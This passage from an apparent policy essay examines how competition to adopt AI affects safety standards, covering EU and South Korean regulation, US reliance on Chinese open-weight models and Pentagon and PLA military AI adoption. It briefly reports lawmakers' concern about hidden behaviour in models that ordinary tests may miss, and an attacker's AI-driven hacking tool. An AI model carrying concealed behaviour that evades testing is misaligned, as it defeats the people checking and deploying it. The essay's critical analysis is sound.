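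The regulation also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. So lawmakers were willing to add a rule when the harm was obvious and the victims were easy to identify.

### South Korea: a law without fines

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies had asked the government to suspend the regulatory provisions, but it refused and offered a grace period on fines instead (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). The US International Trade Administration, which advises exporters, says the science ministry will also defer investigations for at least a year, except in exceptional cases.

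Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that the ministry prioritizes industrial growth over punishing companies. IAPP's critical article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Even without the grace period, a large company would hardly notice the maximum fine, which Park (2026) puts at 30 million won (about $20,000). Deferring investigations matters more than deferring fines, because without them the ministry learns less about what companies are doing.

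South Korea's government also intends to adapt its AI rules to trends in the United States, the European Union and Japan, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*. A delay to the EU's rules could therefore make it easier for South Korea to justify a longer grace period.

AI use has already grown unusually fast in South Korea, so fear of slow adoption is a weak reason for leniency there. But that growth is among individual users, and the Act mainly concerns companies that develop or provide AI.

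Each government slowed or threatened a planned rise in safety standards while AI use was growing quickly. None of these changes clearly eroded existing standards, because the European duties had not yet applied, South Korea had no earlier AI law to weaken, and the American order left state laws in force.

### When competition raises standards

Research on older kinds of regulation doesn't show that governments always compete by loosening their rules. The political scientist David Konisky studied how strictly American states enforced federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. He found that states responded to the states they competed with for investment, but were not especially likely to follow them in loosening enforcement rather than tightening it.

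A large market can also raise standards. American law lets California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal ones, and other states may copy them. Carmakers already had to build cleaner cars for California, so they had less reason to fight the same rule elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. In 2025 California passed a safety law for frontier AI developers, although it had more AI companies to lose than any other state.

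Strict rules in one large market raise standards elsewhere more effectively for AI models than for how they are used. A developer may find it cheaper to build one model that satisfies the strictest large market, but an insurer can easily keep clerks in Germany, where the law might require them, and dismiss those in other countries.

Many sector regulators have also kept their rules. In the United States, a company still needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI software that diagnoses disease from medical scans, although in January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy on some software that advises doctors. The European Union moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act, but ordered the European Commission to write equivalent protections into machinery law by August 2028. Sector regulators already have inspectors and a record of past accidents, so they depend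 less on new AI standards.

### Whether clear rules speed adoption

Abiri argues that well-designed rules can make companies faster. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox", in which companies try new products on real customers under supervision. Abiri reports that the sandbox shortened authorisation times by 40% and that companies completing their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The investment figure is weak evidence, because the regulator chose promising companies. A more careful study that Abiri also cites found that funding rose by about 15%.

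The FDA's median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set deadlines for its decisions. This is evidence that a regulator with enough staff can keep its tests and still decide much sooner. Europe, by contrast, passed a demanding AI law, but the standards companies need to comply with it are late.

Other examples in Abiri's article show that rules do cause delay. A mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot in China by about six months. American banking rules passed after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year, and small banks stopped offering some loans. A fixed compliance cost that barely affects a large bank may ruin an adopter with ten employees. Exemptions or free guidance for small firms would address that problem more precisely than delaying the rules for everyone.

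### Cheap Chinese models and a security objection

American companies that want cheap AI increasingly use Chinese open-weight models, and some members of Congress want to stop them from using these models for sensitive work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a joint investigation on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, accept that the models spread because they are inexpensive, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

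IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that use Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the model.

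The chairmen compare this trend with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought it despite a 2012 warning from Congress, which later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE. DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. A company can therefore change its model much faster than it can retrain its staff, so using a particular cheap model is a poor basis for a lasting lead.

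The committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but they also worry about hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. Cursor's users would have been exposed to any such flaw without knowing where the model came from.

Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the government to provide computing power to American open-weight developers. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) said the investigation would raise costs for American companies and consumers. China has an interest in that argument, but restricting the cheapest models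 probably would raise costs. American developers would also gain from less competition, so the proposals are partly industrial policy.

Limiting which models American companies use would not make the models themselves less dangerous. The committees describe an attacker who used a Chinese open-source hacking tool, running on a DeepSeek model, against several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. Anyone can download such a model, whatever the rules for federal contractors. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes that Washington has no legal way to control published weights.

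Trump's administration has considered a milder measure. According to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, officials were weighing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. With disclosure, Cursor's customers would have known what they were buying, and adopters would face much lower costs than under a ban.

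## Armed forces that compete on speed of adoption

Armies have more to lose than companies from adopting AI too slowly, because they may lose a war rather than customers. No regulator can make two rival armies both test a system before they use it. If competition weakens safety standards anywhere in a diffusion race, we would expect it to do so among armed forces.

### Why inventing a weapon is not enough

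In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that how a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much money it takes and how far a force must reorganise to use it. Under this "adoption-capacity theory", when the main obstacle is money, rich powers adopt first and usually stay ahead. When it is reorganisation, established forces struggle because their officers have built careers around the old methods, and a more flexible rival can overtake them. Horowitz expected a force to adapt more easily if it was young, spent heavily on experiments and defined its task broadly.

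One of his cases is the aircraft carrier. Britain completed the first ship with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and that July aircraft from another British ship destroyed two German airships in their shed. But Britain had just put its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. The US Navy set up its own aviation bureau in 1921, and from 1926 the law required an aviator to command each carrier. American and Japanese officers used exercises to work out how to send large numbers of aircraft on one strike. Japan used six carriers together against Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when British carriers were still flying biplane torpedo bombers. Britain also had less money and expected to fight closer to land, so organisation doesn't explain the whole difference.

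### The dangerous period after fielding

In a 2018 report for the American research organisation RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn expected the risk of nuclear war from AI to be greatest just after the technology gives a force a new ability, such as tracking targets or advising a leader on escalation. During this "break-in period", people make more errors and misunderstand what the system is doing. Experience and better technology should then reduce the risk.

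A system can go through such a period more than once. The American Patriot air-defence system had been in service for almost twenty years when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The sky was full of friendly aircraft, which Patriot's largely automatic software sometimes mistook for missiles. Crews relying on that software shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

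If waiting makes a technology safer, a government has to decide how long to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that each want to be first to use a technology that would give them a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. At the top level, its technology always works and never causes a disaster. Below that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

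The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is $-e$ and a disaster costs both states 1. As in Armstrong's model, $e$ is enmity, but here it is always below 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than share a disaster. Suppose that two states are level and both wait until one has a perfect version. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects $-e/2$. Now suppose that one deploys early. Its attempt causes a disaster with probability $d$ and ends the race, by victory or disaster, with probability $p$. It expects

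$$-d - (1-p)\frac{e}{2}$$

which is better than waiting if

$$d < \frac{pe}{2}$$

With invented values of $p = 0.5$ and enmity $e = 0.6$, a state would accept any risk of disaster below 15%, even though waiting would give both states a perfectly safe version. If both deploy a version with a 5% risk, and neither learns more before the race ends, about one race in ten ends in disaster. Each state's expected payoff is then −0.37, compared with −0.30 if both had waited. At that 5% risk, neither would gain by going early if enmity were below 0.2.

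In the full model, more enmity never makes a race safer, but a gap between the rivals can make it safer or more dangerous. A state that is behind can match its rival's performance only by taking a bigger risk. It takes that risk if enmity is high and its cruder technology has a fair chance of working, so a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are level. If enmity is moderate or the cruder technology is nearly useless, the state that is behind waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. In Armstrong's model, when everyone's capability is public, a smaller lead always makes the leader less careful.

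Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version when the risk of disaster per attempt is above about 20%. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although further cuts would help.

In the model, states gain knowledge at the same rate whether or not they deploy anything. Real armies learn a great deal from use, and in the war in Ukraine both sides have repeatedly revised their drones and jamming equipment. The model's race also ends with the first success, which suits a weapon that could settle a conflict immediately. It suits most military uses of AI much less well, since better supply software doesn't defeat a rival. An army adopting that sort of tool has less reason to gamble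 than the model's states do.

They get similar results when an accident harms only the state that deployed, rather than both sides. They mention that more than 15,000 people died in military aviation accidents on American soil while the United States was rushing new aircraft into service in the Second World War.

### What the Pentagon ordered

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told officials to treat adoption rates as decisive and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

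Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with the security approvals software needs to run on military networks. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in statute. Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how it affected their missions. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a budget review.

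Law professor Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risked trading oversight for speed, and noted that it names no controls to make up for the waived ones. Hegseth didn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may not learn which tests it has dropped. By February, officials were telling reporters that the services were struggling to balance speed with safety, according to MeriTalk (2026).

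Unlike Binance's co-chief executive, Hegseth gave competition as his reason for loosening controls. His memorandum is therefore the clearest evidence that a diffusion race can lead an organisation to lower its safety standard deliberately. It is weaker evidence about what testers and security officers then did. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for commercial AI, on 31 August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Testers were evidently still running checks, though updating a model from an approved supplier may be quicker.

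Adoption grew very fast. According to an official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), about 80,000 people in the Department used generative AI when Trump's second term began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them almost every day, and staff had created 100,000 agents. The weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) is higher than Harper's total for everyone who had ever used the platform, so officials were probably counting in different ways. Most of this use is office work, where a mistake usually does less damage than one in a weapon.

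Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners aim for a first working capability by 1 October 2027. They also want new career paths in robotics, the kind of reorganisation that Horowitz thought decisive. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent notes that France won the war.

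### Fewer people to test the weapons

The office that independently checks whether American weapons work had already shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any function that the law didn't require. The table shows the results, using figures from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

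| | Before the cut | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes to oversee | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |
| Programmes per post | 3.0 | 3.8 (January 2026) |

The office dropped a third of its programmes, but each person still had more work. Staff told GAO that they were overseeing weapons outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings. They also worried that the services could use a fast-track buying route to avoid some tests. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress noting that the oversight office covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. The members also complained that the public annual reports had disappeared from the oversight office's website.

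The cut lowers the safety standard, but it is probably not erosion as defined here. Hegseth cited redundancy and savings of more than $300 million a year, and the cut came seven months before the AI strategy. It also covered every kind of weapon, including those without AI. Still, the strategy pushes more systems towards the troops while the cut leaves fewer people to examine them.

Congress put nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up adoption, while others order the defence department to write standards for its use of AI.

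### What China's army wants from AI

Evidence about China is much thinner. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has integrated AI, because reliable information is lacking. Procurement requests are probably the best source, since they show what units are trying to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds prototypes and short buying deadlines in these requests, so Chinese officers are in a hurry too. CSET uses this finding to argue for faster American buying and experiments, so one side's haste can give the other a reason to hurry.

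Chinese specialists have been frank about the obstacles to adopting military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and other defence experts. Several doubted that the PLA could build trustworthy systems, and some thought its testing and military standards were too weak. They also worried about unintended escalation, civilian deaths and fire on their own troops. The articles predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of what these experts feared than of what the PLA can now do. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* adds dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff and centralised decision-making. Horowitz's theory would identify the last two as obstacles, and more money alone would not remove them.

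China's leaders also want weapons that they can control. A defence ministry spokesman said in March that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about American demands on AI companies, so the statement was partly a criticism of Washington. But a Chinese military article described by DT Next also argues that commanders must make the final decisions because nobody can see how an AI system reaches its answers.

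A leader's wish for control can also speed up adoption. An analyst writing for War on the Rocks connects Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers with his enthusiasm for military AI, arguing that Xi distrusts his commanders' competence and hopes machines will make up for it. But such a leader has little reason to trust a system that neither he nor his generals can understand, so he may well buy advisory software quickly and hold back weapons that choose their own targets.

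### Failures that wait for a war

Commanders have their own reasons to demand reliable systems, because a drone that loses its way wastes an attack, and one that hits its own side kills people the commander is responsible for. Many other adopters lack this motive for care. An insurer, for example, can profit from software that wrongly refuses claims.

But a commander can act on that motive only after finding the fault, and faults are hard to find in peacetime. American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran about three metres too deep and often failed to explode. The navy had hardly ever fired one with a live warhead, because torpedoes were expensive. When captains complained, ordnance officials blamed the crews, and the navy did not fix the last of the main faults until the autumn of 1943. Thrift caused this failure, but a race that shortens testing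 could cause similar ones.

AI makes peacetime testing even harder, because an enemy will try to deceive the software and will save its best tricks for the war. If thousands of drones run the same program, one trick could defeat them all on the first day. A force that had replaced its older weapons would then have few others to use.

Faults that harm people outside the military can also stay hidden. After a Patriot killed the Tornado's crew, the British and American governments investigated, and Britain published its findings the next year. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the military at first called the strike "righteous". It admitted the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had traced the victims. People rather than AI misjudged that target, but a faulty targeting program could stay hidden in the same way, and for much longer in a place that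 reporters can't reach.

### Who can say no

Each armed force mostly sets its own standard. Congress could protect a test by writing it into statute, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee took a step in that direction in July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Hegseth ordered the Department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which stops suppliers from keeping stricter limits of their own. Domestic law does not bind rival armies, and although Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, neither country can inspect the other's command software. In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham.

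The Department could withdraw a chatbot from GenAI.mil in a day, and most of its users would go back to working as they did in 2025. It could ground a faulty drone almost as quickly if it still had other weapons and people trained to use them. It cannot take back a strike, and a rival that has already responded to a false warning may not believe an apology. A command with its own general, budget and career paths would also be hard to close, because thousands of officers would depend on it for promotion. Reorganising in this way may give the United States a lasting lead, but it would also make a mistaken way of fighting harder to abandon.
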